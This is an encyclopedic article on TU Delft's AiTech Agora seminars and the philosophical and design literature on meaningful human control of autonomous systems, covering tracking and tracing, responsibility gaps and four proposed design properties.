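# The TU Delft AiTech Agora seminars and the idea of meaningful human control

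## The AiTech Agora: organisers, talks and recordings

The AiTech Agora was a series of talks at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands, organised by the university's AiTech research programme. AiTech was inviting researchers and students to the meetings by October 2019, and the latest talk with a known event page took place in June 2022. The programme had one theme, "meaningful human control", which concerns how people can keep control over machines and software that act on their own, and stay responsible for what those systems do.

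The phrase "meaningful human control" is older than the programme and comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, introduced it to that debate in 2013, and diplomats took it up in 2014 at the United Nations talks in Geneva. The word "meaningful" matters because a soldier who presses a button each time a computer gives the signal has some control over the weapon, but Article 36 argued that this is too little. The phrase does not specify how much control would be enough.

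Philosophers found the idea of meaningful human control useful because of an older worry, which Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in 2004. A responsibility gap arises when a system causes harm and it is not fair to hold any person responsible for it. Suppose that a car which learned to drive from data kills a pedestrian. The passenger was not driving. The engineers wrote a learning procedure and could not have foreseen this manoeuvre, and the manufacturer ran every test that the law requires. Each of them has a decent excuse, so even a better investigation would find nobody to blame.

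Meaningful human control, as defined at Delft, is the kind of control over an autonomous system that makes it fair to hold people responsible for what the system does. The TU Delft philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published the first full account in 2018. They set two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons (tracking), and its outcomes must be traceable to a suitably placed person (tracing). In its AiTech news of July 2022, TU Delft still described responsibility gaps as the problem the concept is meant to solve.

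### AiTech

The university launched AiTech in 2018, according to AlgoSoc's *Symposium and Opening Centre for Meaningful Human Control* (2024), an announcement by a Dutch research group on algorithms and society. TU Delft's *Human control of artificial intelligence* says it began after the association of Dutch universities started a research programme on the digital society. Karel Luyben, then Delft's rector, asked the computer scientist Inald Lagendijk and Van den Hoven, who works on the ethics of information technology, whether the university could play a part in the programme. The two professors walked around the campus and found artificial intelligence already in use in decision-support software, robots, drones and nearly self-driving cars. The researchers they met were enthusiastic, but when pressed, most were not entirely sure how the AI worked or what an error in its input would lead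 to.

Lagendijk complained that institutes issue codes of behaviour but pay little attention to how engineers are supposed to meet them. AiTech was meant to fill this gap. Elisa Giaccardi joined from industrial design and Martijn Wisse from mechanical engineering, with Luuk Mur as secretary. Eight postdoctoral researchers from four faculties were to work for two years, dividing their time between two faculties and AiTech's own premises. The budget was €2 million, half from the university's executive board and half from the faculties.

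Applicants had to propose a project that would raise awareness of human control, lead to a technical application, and define human control for the case at hand in a form the researcher could quantify. The last requirement is hard to meet because the concept depends on when blame is fair, which has no unit of measurement. Lagendijk had modest expectations and said he would be delighted if two years produced four or five examples in which the team had defined the concept more clearly and built it into a technical system.

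AiTech used civilian cases to explain meaningful human control to outsiders. TU Delft's *What is meaningful human control?* describes two. In the first, a hiring algorithm misjudges an applicant, who misses out on the job and wants a person to consider the application properly. In the second, the price of an Uber ride rises sharply as people flee a terrorist attack, and they want somebody to let them leave without spending $100. For both cases, AiTech defined meaningful control as a way to affect the outcome, so that users, designers or developers can take responsibility and act on it.

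The people in the street need someone with the power to change a price at once, and an override switch in the right hands would serve them well. An override does little for the applicant, who needs someone to read the file and answer for the decision, and who would have a grievance even if the second reading changed nothing. AiTech's working definition therefore combined the power to intervene with the standing to answer for a result, although either can exist without the other.

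The programme's stated aims were to understand what meaningful human control implies for science, design and engineering; to build, test and break systems in practice and learn from them; and to develop teaching on the subject. AiTech usually calls itself a programme on its website. Alessandro Bozzon, a member who spoke at the Agora in 2022, calls it an institute, and the organisers of a 2024 event call it an initiative. "Programme" fits best because it began with fixed-term funding and with researchers who kept their places in the faculties. Lagendijk was scientific director in late 2019. By July 2022 the programme was led by David Abbink, a professor of human-robot interaction and an early member of the core team, according to an announcement of one of his lectures (HCAIS, 2022).

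### The meetings and the talks

AiTech was meant to be open from the start. It followed the economist Mariana Mazzucato's proposal that a research programme set a distant goal and let researchers find their own routes to it, even in competition with each other. Lagendijk and Mur added that anyone connected with the field could take part, probably through lectures and other gatherings. The Agora seems to have put that intention into practice. TU Delft's *1st AiTech Symposium* (2019), a report on a one-day event that September, ends by inviting researchers and students to "the weekly AiTech Agora meetings" to exchange ideas and find collaborators.

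The seminars seem to have become less frequent by 2022. AiTech sent biweekly invitations through a mailing list, and the two documented talks of that year took place on Wednesdays two weeks apart, from 12:30 to 14:00. People attended in a room at TU Delft or online, and in either case wrote to AiTech first.

University pages and speakers' own pages give the title and the argument of four talks. Mario Sosa Hidalgo gave the earliest, "Of data scientists and AI: from critique to reflective practice", on 18 November 2020. In *Presentation at AITech Agora (TU Delft)*, listed in the research portal of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, Sosa Hidalgo (2020) describes research then in progress on how data scientists make sense of the ways they produce knowledge, and how their reflections compare with others' critiques of data science. The short description reports no findings. The question bears on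 responsibility because tracing a bad outcome back through the chain of design often leads to a data scientist, and it matters whether that person had already thought about the limits of the method.

Paul Pangaro, who teaches human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, spoke the following month. In *Cybernetics, AI, and Ethical Conversations*, Pangaro (2020) recalls that artificial intelligence came out of cybernetics, the study of how systems with a purpose, living or technical, set and reach their goals. Cybernetics grew out of the Macy Meetings, conversations in the 1940s and 1950s among people from many disciplines. In Pangaro's view, today's AI polarises people, pushes irrelevant products at them, spreads social bias and monitors their lives. He calls it a pandemic, in the literal sense of something bad that affects everybody. He argues that no single discipline can deal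 with these problems, so he wants to revive the Macy Meetings across disciplines, countries and generations.

The other half of Pangaro's talk was about design. He distinguishes options, which are whatever is possible, from choices, which are the options that are viable and suit this user at this moment. The distinction is part of an approach to interfaces that he bases on the "ethical imperative" of the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, a rule to act so as to increase the number of choices. If a route planner displays forty ways home, perhaps three of them are choices, and in Pangaro's view a good interface helps the user find those three.

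If the software works out which three routes suit the driver, it has made much of the decision before the driver begins to choose, which is a problem for human control. Pangaro would presumably reply that the driver and the software should work out the options together. He proposes conversation as the model for interaction between people and machines, and draws on Gordon Pask, the British cyberneticist with whom he took his doctorate. A designer would have to test whether a system that talks with its user in this way leaves the user more in control or only feels more agreeable. Pangaro gave the talk as a conversation with a "Deborah Foster", probably the Deborah Forster who was on the research team of Delft's Centre for Meaningful Human Control in 2024.

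On 8 June 2022 Kostas Tsiakas, a postdoctoral researcher in human-centred design at Delft, discussed similar matters from a machine learning perspective. *Designing Human-AI interactions using Explainable and Human-in-the-Loop AI* (Tsiakas, 2022) draws on three prototypes from healthcare and education: socially assistive robots, computer vision for assessing a person's cognitive abilities, and learning games that adapt to the player. He compared how much each system does by itself and how much different kinds of users take part in its learning and decisions. He argued for building explainable AI and human-in-the-loop methods into the design process. Explainable AI explains to people why a system produced its output. A human in the loop takes part in or approves the system's decisions, but may not be able to change anything.

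A child who plays an adaptive game is in the loop at every move, since each answer shapes the next task, but has no say in what the game teaches. A therapist who sets the goals of the exercise may use the system only once a week and still have far more control over it. Tsiakas's attention to different types of users is useful because "the human" in such a system is usually several people with unequal powers.

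Alessandro Bozzon was the only one of the four speakers to declare meaningful human control as his subject. When he spoke on 25 May 2022, he was a professor of human-centred artificial intelligence at Delft and had recently joined AiTech's core team. Bozzon (2022), in *Designing and Engineering for Meaningful Human Control*, calls himself a novice in the concept and wonders how his own work relates to it. He planned to look for an answer by comparing some of his publications with an AiTech paper that proposes four properties for engineers to build into a system, and by putting the open problems to the audience. He already had more than ten years of research behind him on artificial intelligence, human-computer interaction and data science. Even allowing for modesty, his uncertainty suggests that, about three and a half years after AiTech began, much work remained to turn the philosophers'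 definition into engineering practice.

These four talks are a small sample from a series that met weekly or fortnightly, and may not be typical. Bozzon, Pangaro and Tsiakas all work on human-computer interaction, and the fourth speaker studied the people who build the models. None of the four talked about weapons. Judging by these talks, the Agora applied "meaningful human control" to schools, clinics and everyday computer use, far from the Geneva debates on weapons. Four talks are too few to show that philosophers and lawyers stayed away.

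### The recordings

They certainly had a place at the symposium of 26 September 2019, for which a full programme survives. Giaccardi organised the day with Maria Luce Lupetti, a fellow design researcher. Lagendijk opened it, and Van den Hoven and Santoni de Sio then discussed the ethics of AI from the standpoint of meaningful human control. After them, according to TU Delft's *1st AiTech Symposium*, Evgeni Aizenberg spoke on designing for human rights and Luciano Cavalcante Siebert on uncertainty as a driving force towards meaningful control. In the afternoon, Niek Beckers spoke on measuring how far users trust an intelligent system, Arkady Zgonnikov on how predictable the interaction between people and AI is, and Abbink on engineering. In the two guest keynotes, Gerhard Fischer discussed trade-offs between AI and human-centred design, and Erwin Boer asked when an autonomous vehicle in a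 dangerous situation should use the human at all.

Some of the talks challenged the theme. Delft Design for Values' *Videos 1st AiTech Symposium on Meaningful Human Control Now Online* reports that Giaccardi spoke about the difficulty of keeping control once autonomous systems meet the unpredictability of daily life. Lupetti argued that the stories people tell about autonomous machines also need attention, and that designers can make objects that let people explore each story's implications. A year into the programme on meaningful human control, the meaning of the concept was still under discussion. In two interactive sessions, the audience and speakers discussed what makes AI systems controversial and worked through examples of AI failures to find out what they meant by the term and where a person should step in.

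AiTech put videos of all the presentations on Collegerama, an online platform for recorded lectures. It also had a YouTube channel with at least one Agora talk. Pangaro's blog post of 14 December 2020 links to his recording there, as number eleven in a playlist. The link does not identify the other videos, so the number of recorded Agora talks is unclear.

The channel also gives AiTech a documented link to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, or what is good. Volunteers at StampyAI, a group that answers questions about AI safety, maintain the *AI Alignment Research Dataset* of Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022), a collection of more than 14,000 documents on alignment and safety. They list "AiTech - TU Delft" among its video sources, alongside the channels of Rob Miles, who explains AI safety to a general audience,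 and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger.

The listing shows only that somebody in the alignment community judged the Delft videos relevant enough to collect. It is not evidence that alignment researchers watched them, or that anyone at AiTech had alignment in mind. Much of the rest of the collection comes from sites such as LessWrong, a discussion forum, and the maintainers warn that its posts give too much weight to doom and existential risk. The Delft talks about job applicants, learning games and data scientists start from more everyday harms.

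### After June 2022

Tsiakas's talk is the latest Agora meeting with a known event page. The available material has no complete list of speakers and no announcement that the series had ended, so it is unknown when or why the meetings stopped.

On 1 October 2024 the university opened a Centre for Meaningful Human Control, with Abbink as scientific director and Cavalcante Siebert and Zgonnikov, both speakers at the 2019 symposium, as co-directors. The European Parliament, the Netherlands Court of Audit and the Dutch vehicle authority each sent a speaker to the opening. *Symposium and opening centre of Meaningful Human Control* (2024), the invitation from Mondai, the Delft venue that hosted the event, also announced the first research handbook on the subject. The handbook's introduction, *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues,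 2024), has six authors, including Van den Hoven and Santoni de Sio, who had defined the concept in 2018.

TU Delft's *Meaningful Human Control Center* describes the Centre as consolidating the university's expertise on the subject, "including the AiTech" and a separate project on automated driving that ran from 2017 to 2021. The Centre therefore inherits AiTech's knowledge, and many of the same people run it, but the description does not mention the Agora. Delft also had a seminar series in 2024 on meaningful human-AI interactions for a digital society, where Merel Noorman of Tilburg University gave a talk on 5 June titled *Meaningful Human-AI interaction?* (Noorman, 2024).

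## The philosophers' view: a system must respond to human reasons and trace back to a person

By 2018 many governments and campaigners wanted meaningful human control over weapons, but they had no detailed theory from which an engineer could work out what to build. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person in the loop is not enough. That person may influence one part of a process while the morally important part runs elsewhere, or may know as little as a soldier who presses a button when a computer signals. Causal influence is also insufficient, because an operator whose deliberate act changes the outcome may still be unable to respond sensibly under the circumstances or may misunderstand what the machine can do. Criminal law likewise usually requires knowledge,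 intention, capacity and opportunity for a guilty verdict. A state could declare the operator answerable for everything the machine does, but the two philosophers warn that this might be unfair and that courts might struggle to enforce it.

### From one mind to a system of people and machines

People were asking what kind of control makes blame fair long before computers existed. If genes, brains and upbringing cause everything people do, it is hard to see how anyone is in control of anything. Abbink and colleagues connect meaningful human control to this worry, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called "the spectre of creeping exculpation".

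Libertarians about free will answer that humans have a special power to escape such causes. Sceptics reply that nobody has this power, so nobody is ever responsible. Compatibilists hold that a person can be responsible for an action with ordinary causes, provided that the person had the right kind of rational control over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on compatibilism without claiming to settle the dispute. Their choice is practical because compatibilists look at how a decision comes about, which a designer can influence. If responsibility depended on a power unique to humans, handing a decision to a machine might automatically destroy that responsibility, and if the sceptics were right, there would be no responsibility to preserve.

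They adopt the version called "guidance control", from a 1998 book by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. A person has guidance control over an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A process responds to reasons if, in a wide enough range of circumstances, it would recognise a strong reason to act differently and change the action. An agoraphobic who sees somebody in the street who needs rescue may fully accept that she ought to go out but still be unable to, in which case her process fails to respond to that reason.

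Ownership requires people to see that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for it, and to have evidence for both beliefs. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the coin is random and cannot blame it afterwards. A brainwashed person's decisions may respond to reasons perfectly well, but that person does not have ownership because the process behind the decisions belongs to somebody else.

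Fischer and Ravizza's account concerns a single mind. To apply it to drones and cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on philosophers who think that the human mind extends beyond the brain into tools and surroundings. If an autonomous system is part of the process through which people act, the two requirements cover the whole arrangement of people, devices and rules. This step is the boldest in the argument and the least defended, but a reader who thinks the mind is confined to the brain could still accept the result as a standard for design.

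### Tracking

Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and its details come from Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge. Suppose that a viewer is watching Federer beat Nadal in the Wimbledon final and goes to the kitchen for coffee. On her return she sees Federer serve for the match, switches off and concludes that he has won. In fact rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final, which Federer also won. Play later resumed and Federer did win. Her belief is true and she has good grounds for it, yet she does not know that he won. According to Nozick, a person S knows a proposition P when four things hold:

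1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. If P were not true, S would not believe P.
4. If P were true, S would believe P.

The viewer fails the third test because she would have believed Federer had won even if he had lost. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same test to a military system that reports whether children are present at a target. The system tracks that fact if it would report children when they were present but not when they were absent. A probabilistic system can pass, but somebody has to decide how reliable it must be for its purpose.

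Their clearest example is a program that learns to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. Suppose a test set has 50 photographs of wolves, all on snow, and 50 of huskies, all on grass (the numbers are invented). A program that has learned only to look for snow labels all 100 correctly. If the backgrounds were swapped, it would get all 100 wrong. With half of each animal on each background, it would get 50 right, which is no better than chance. So we can't tell from the first score what the program would do with a husky on snow, which is the case that Nozick's third test covers.

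Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin made the original classifier faulty on purpose. For a 2016 paper, they chose its training photographs so that it would learn to detect snow, because they wanted to see whether people would notice. The example therefore illustrates the failure well but doesn't show how often it happens by accident.

Whether a system tracks a fact can also depend on who is using it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a fuel gauge that always reads ten per cent too high. A crew that knows about the error can still work out the fuel level, but a new crew cannot.

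The philosophers require a system to track the facts and also to follow the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and put them into effect. If the figures at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives rather than children, the commander's reasons change, and the system's behaviour must change with them. A weapon that detected children without error but fired anyway would fail this requirement, even though it would pass Nozick's test.

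A system can respond to human reasons even if the machine in it has no moral understanding, because the people around the machine and the place where it works can help keep its behavior in line with those reasons. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might stay under meaningful human control in a lane that cyclists cannot enter. Which reasons a system should respond to, and how readily, also depends on the setting. A care robot should respond to a user's distress more readily than a robot in a shop, and an automated car should obey every traffic rule and some unwritten conventions, but perhaps not its driver's own interpretation of them.

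### Tracing

A drunk driver may be unable to respond to any reason at the moment of the crash. People blame him anyway, because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving, and his responsibility traces back to that choice. Tracing can also clear a driver if somebody tampered with his brakes or drugged his tea, because responsibility then traces back to that person.

When a machine is involved, responsibility usually traces back through several people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a pilot whose aircraft has a collision avoidance system, which swerves away from other planes faster than a human could. Pilots normally defer to it in an emergency, but they may override it, for instance when the pilot of the other plane is obviously overriding theirs. If the cockpit does not let a pilot do what he ought to do, the question is whether he had met his duty to check the system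 before relying on it, or to have somebody inspect it for him. If he skipped the check, his responsibility traces back to that omission. If he did everything required of him, he still had to trust engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and the responsibility may lie with one of them or with designers who did not properly understand their own system. Designers also have a duty to make this check reasonably easy for the user.

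The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also accept that others may rightly blame them for those effects. Being "in the position to understand" is enough for both requirements, so a manufacturer presumably cannot avoid responsibility by choosing to remain ignorant.

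The condition is strict because one person must meet both demands. A weapon's programmers might know exactly how limited it is but feel no responsibility for its use, since they assume that the commanders will decide wisely. The commanders might accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Together the two groups have the necessary knowledge and the willingness to answer for the result, but no one person has both, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap.

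They doubt that a rule putting the general in charge would close it. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including its range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could take over its software, and how well trained the operators are. A regulation cannot give a general that knowledge, so training and licensing become part of the design. The purpose of tracing is as much to have someone who can prevent an accident as to have someone to blame for it.

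### Other people's reasons, and bad ones

In this account, the tracked reasons can be those of designers, programmers or legislators, not only the operator's. A car that prevents its driver from speeding can therefore be under meaningful human control even when the driver wants to go faster.

Meaningful human control does not make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. They hold that the weapon meets both conditions, because it follows the commander's reasons and the attack traces directly back to a culpable person.

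This verdict is hard to reconcile with their own definition. The tracking condition concerns the *relevant* moral reasons, and the laws of war are surely relevant to an attack, yet here the commander's wrong reasons count as the relevant ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that people can agree on the condition and still disagree about whether a given system meets it, because deciding which reasons are "relevant" involves a moral judgement.

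### Ranking reasons by their closeness to behaviour

The word "relevant" also leaves engineers with too many candidate reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, try to order them. A car steers right because its driver intends to steer right, but also because she wants to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day. They call the reasons closest to the car's behaviour proximal and the more distant ones distal. Laws and social norms are more distal than the driver's own plans. Closeness depends more on relative order and simplicity than on time. Someone on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater has a proximal intention, even though the signal takes about 14 minutes to arrive.

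Mecacci and Santoni de Sio test the scale on dual-mode cars, in which driver and software share the driving. In 2016 a Tesla Model S in "autopilot" mode failed to recognise a lorry crossing its path, and the driver, who had ignored repeated warnings to take the wheel, died in the crash. Tesla's defence was that he had not been monitoring the car properly. Measured by proximal reasons, the car was under his control, since it would have braked if he had pressed the pedal. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that this would be enough for an old-fashioned car, but not for a dual-mode one. The driver also intended to arrive safely, and the car did not respond to that intention. Besides failing to recognise the lorry, it could not detect that the driver was not going to step in. If it had, it could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane. More automation can therefore mean more human control,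 if it makes a car respond better to what people want from the journey.

To show how a designer might use the scale, they offer two rules:

1. Respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that remain, respond to the most proximal.

In one of their stories, Lucy insists on driving home through fog, and the car lets her until it has to swerve around a wreck she has not seen. Her neighbour John reaches the same wreck on autopilot and would rather not stop. The car disables his steering wheel and pedals and pulls over, and a voice orders him to get out and help. It does this because the legal duty of rescue is more distal than his wish to go home.

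They present the rules as an illustration and accept that another policy could favour the driver's freedom. But the rules assume that the more distal reason is the better one, which is doubtful. If a driver crosses a solid white line to avoid a child, her proximal intention conflicts with the traffic code. The car would have to stop her unless someone had entered the protection of life as an even more distal reason. The scale is useful for listing the relevant reasons, but how distal a reason is remains a poor measure of its importance.

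Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also address the objection that no car is intelligent enough to recognise reasons and notice conflicts between them. They argue that the requirement applies to the whole system, so its human members or a well-designed road can supply what the software lacks.

### In what sense a system tracks a reason

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, objects that this literature uses the word "reason" for two things. A motivating reason is what moves somebody to act, typically a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of the action. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain, that is her motivating reason, but if the day stays dry, she had no normative reason to take it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio put intentions, plans and norms on their scale, and Veluwenkamp says these are not, strictly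 speaking, reasons.

Veluwenkamp argues from the idea of guidance control that a system should track normative reasons. A drug addict acts on a motivating reason, since she craves the high and believes that the drug will bring it, but she cannot respond to the facts that count against taking it. If motivating reasons were the measure, she would count as being in control. Veluwenkamp adds that the distal reasons on the scale are not necessarily normative either, because people can be mistaken at any distance, whether about which exit to take or about what is good for their careers.

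The addict argument is convincing. In the case of the unlawful attack, the commander had no good reason to launch it, and the weapon could not respond to the legal reasons against it. On Veluwenkamp's reading, the weapon would therefore seem to fail the tracking condition, and the attack would no longer be under meaningful human control, even though it is clear whom to blame.

His other objection is that tracking cannot show who is responsible if everyone has the same reasons. Some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that all normative reasons are the same for everyone. If the only reason to visit one's mother is the happiness the visit produces, there is equal reason to visit a stranger who would enjoy it just as much. On such a theory, the operator and the designer of a car have the same reasons, so a car that tracks one person's reasons tracks everybody's.

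Veluwenkamp sees three options for defenders of the account. They could reject those moral theories, which is a drawback because many people accept them. They could settle for motivating reasons and give up the support of Fischer and Ravizza. Or they could let tracing alone determine who is responsible, and use tracking only to check that a system responds to the right reasons and facts. He prefers this last option. The 2018 account would lose little by it, because his evidence that tracking is supposed to assign responsibility comes from later papers, including the one on dual-mode cars, and tracing already led to particular people.

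This view is harder for engineers to implement. A car can detect some of a driver's intentions from her hands on the wheel, but it cannot detect which facts make a turn a good idea, so someone has to decide that beforehand. The title of Suryana's 2026 dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, indicates that researchers at Delft are still working on this.

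### Responsibility gaps or control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) raise a more radical objection in *The risks of autonomous machines*. They argue that responsibility gaps, the problem meaningful human control is meant to solve, do not exist. In their view, when a machine causes harm, either nobody is to blame, as in many accidents, or the blame is indirect and falls on designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators.

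Veluwenkamp and Hindriks develop the argument in *Artificial agents* (2024), which defines a responsibility gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what a machine or an organisation did, although no human being can be blamed for it. They argue that this definition contradicts itself. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and nobody can have a reason to do the impossible, so it must be possible to assign the blame. They suspect that people believe in gaps because they picture a human in the machine's place. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, for example, observed that a human who did what an autonomous weapon might do would face a war crimes charge. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a machine without moral understanding is more like a young child, and nobody thinks blame is missing when a young child does harm.

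The contradiction depends on how Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define the gap. If a gap is only harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, the idea is coherent. But then they can ask what distinguishes it from ordinary bad luck.

Their own answer is risk. A machine has what they call a control gap when its control over events falls short of the moral control it should have or, if it cannot understand morality, should imitate. A drunk driver has such a gap as soon as he starts the engine, even if he hits no one, while a careful driver who crashes because the sun blinds her does not. The people who design, build and regulate a machine have a duty to close its control gaps. They are to blame for leaving one open even if nothing happens, and indirectly to blame for any accident that results. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny that making fewer mistakes than people is enough to make a machine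 acceptable, since the standard for machines may be higher.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci rejected the view that the responsibility gap is a false problem in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), two years before Hindriks and Veluwenkamp published their objection. The earlier paper still suggests a reply, because it distinguishes several forms of responsibility, each with its own gap, whereas the charge of incoherence concerns only blame. Veluwenkamp has since revised the concept of a responsibility gap, dividing it in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) into cases where people cannot tell who is responsible and cases where control is misaligned.

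Meaningful human control still has a role under this objection, but a smaller one. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list it as one of four ways to close a control gap, alongside turning the machine into a moral agent, surrounding it with safety barriers, and restricting where and how it operates. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think the separate traffic lane helps bring the car under meaningful human control, though somebody must still understand the car and answer for it. On the other view, the car needs less control because the lane lowers the risk.

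## The designers' view: four properties to build into a system

Tracking and tracing describe what a finished system should achieve. An engineer must still work out whose reasons count, how software could recognise a moral reason, and how to check that an operator understands the machine. Thirteen researchers in the AiTech programme took up these questions in *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), which proposes four properties that a team can work on throughout a system's life. The journal *AI and Ethics* published the paper in 2022. TU Delft summarised it in a news item of 18 May, *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics* (2022), and Bozzon discussed the paper at the Agora a week later.

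The group included engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers, among them Van den Hoven and Veluwenkamp. They knew the value they wanted (meaningful human control) and the principle that should produce it (tracking and tracing), but not what to build. So they collected ideas, grouped them by theme and condensed the themes into four properties:

1. The system has an explicit moral operational design domain, and the AI stays inside it.
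2. People and AI have appropriate and mutually compatible representations of the system and its surroundings.
3. The relevant people have enough ability and authority over the system to act on their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect what the AI does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

Nothing in this method guarantees that the list is complete. The group regard the properties as necessary for meaningful human control but not sufficient.

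They illustrate the four properties with two imagined systems. One is a car that can normally complete a whole trip by itself. Its maker advertises this, but the driver must supervise at all times and take over when alerted by a visual signal and a loud sound. The driver may take both hands off the wheel, and the car does not check whether anyone is paying attention.

The other system screens job applicants, who answer an employer's questions on video. Software scores them on traits such as creativity and conscientiousness, based on their facial expressions, words and tone of voice. It was trained on videos of current employees and their annual performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists the applicants who reach it. Nobody gets an explanation of the scores, and applicants never see their own. The employer wants to save money and hopes for a more diverse workforce.

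### The moral operational design domain

Carmakers already specify an operational design domain, which is the set of road, weather and traffic conditions in which an automated system can work. Outside those conditions, the driver is responsible. The *moral* operational design domain also covers where the system ought to work. A hammer can injure someone, but everybody knows it is for nails. The limits of a car or a hiring program are less obvious, so a team has to write them down.

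The team would list the people, objects and relationships in the system's environment and use interviews, workshops and past cases to find out which moral reasons matter to whom. It would then build in limits, such as geofencing that confines a drone to a mapped area, or the software in some aircraft that blocks any command that would take the plane outside its safe range. Writing down the domain supports tracing because it makes people aware of what they are answerable for. The limits support tracking by keeping the system's behaviour within what people consider right.

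For the car, the relevant reasons might include safety, shorter journeys and independence for older people. Suppose the team specifies only dry motorways in daylight, without asking who the car should drive. The car could then meet its specification while carrying an elderly owner who bought it for her independence and cannot take over in time.

In the hiring case, the employer wants less discrimination and more applicants, while applicants want a say in how they present themselves. A team might specify which vacancies and languages the software can handle but overlook applicants with partial facial paralysis, whose faces it would score like any others. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that it may sometimes be right not to use AI.

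They concede that moral limits are the hardest to enforce, because people disagree about them and many of the considerations cannot be quantified. They expect the boundary to stay blurred and want people, not the AI, to decide when to depart from it. Anyone who decides this needs to know what the system is doing and have the power to change it.

### Compatible representations

A representation is a model of who does what, what the goal is, and what each party can and cannot do. People carry it in their heads, and software contains it as data or as assumptions in the code. The two models may differ but must be compatible. A car becomes dangerous when the driver believes the car is in control but the software treats the driver as in control. This property mainly supports tracking, because a system cannot respond to a reason it cannot register.

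A team would specify what information the people and the software need about each other, and in how much detail, then design the displays, the training and the software's model of human behaviour to match. For example, a car may need only a pedestrian's position and path, or it may also need the person's age and likely intention. One technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers people's goals from their actions, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that it is probably not enough, because people systematically depart from the rational planning it assumes.

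The imagined car fails in two ways. Advertising leads its driver to overestimate what the car can do, and the car has no information about the driver's attention, so it sounds the same alarm whether the driver is asleep or alert.

The hiring software fails because its measure of competence doesn't match the employer's. The employer may think of creativity as finding new solutions, but the software scores it by whatever facial or vocal features were associated with good reviews. If managers had favoured talkative employees, quiet applicants would score badly, the employer would conclude that they lacked ideas, and without explanations nobody would notice the mistake.

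### Ability, authority and responsibility

For the third property the group borrow a rule from research on human-machine systems by Frank Flemisch and colleagues, which amounts to an inequality:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should answer only for what they have the authority to control, and have authority only over what they are able to control. Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. This is meant to keep people from becoming scapegoats for systems they could not influence. A team would check both conditions for each role and, where either fails, change the training, the controls or the division of work.

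The driver of the imagined car has full responsibility, and the wheel and pedals give her full authority. Her ability declines as she stops following the traffic, and over the years she may also lose some of her driving skill. A last-second warning doesn't restore her ability. The maker could monitor her attention and have the car fall back to a safe state when her attention lapses, or accept more of the responsibility itself.

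The hiring manager is allowed to choose anyone, but if she only signs off on the software's list, her authority exceeds her ability to judge the list. Showing her the assessments after the selection closes would not help.

The inequality also holds if nobody has any responsibility, so something else has to ensure that someone is responsible.

### Links between actions and people

The fourth property does this by requiring links in two directions. The forward link means that whoever makes a morally significant decision about the system knows at the time that they are responsible for it. The backward link means that others can readily find the human decisions that led to any outcome. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the tracing condition of 2018, because the links must be open to inspection.

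A team would keep a log of decisions about design, policy and use. The team could add a value hierarchy, a diagram that breaks a broad value into norms and then into technical requirements, to show why each requirement is there. The system's explanations can also remind users of their duties, as the voice does in Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's story when it orders John out of his car.

Suppose the automated car crashes and its recorder shows that the alarm sounded. If the maker kept no record of who decided against monitoring the driver, investigators can trace responsibility no further than the driver.

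In the hiring case, a rejected applicant could trace the result to the pass mark and the employer who set it. But the score also depends on performance reviews by managers who didn't know they were helping to train a hiring program. The forward link was missing when the managers wrote those reviews, and it can't be added afterwards by keeping a log.

### How much is enough?

Each property is a matter of degree. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say a system that completely lacks one of them is not under meaningful human control, but they don't specify how much of each is enough. So one team might approve the car because its drivers take a training course, and another might reject it because no course keeps people attentive for hours.

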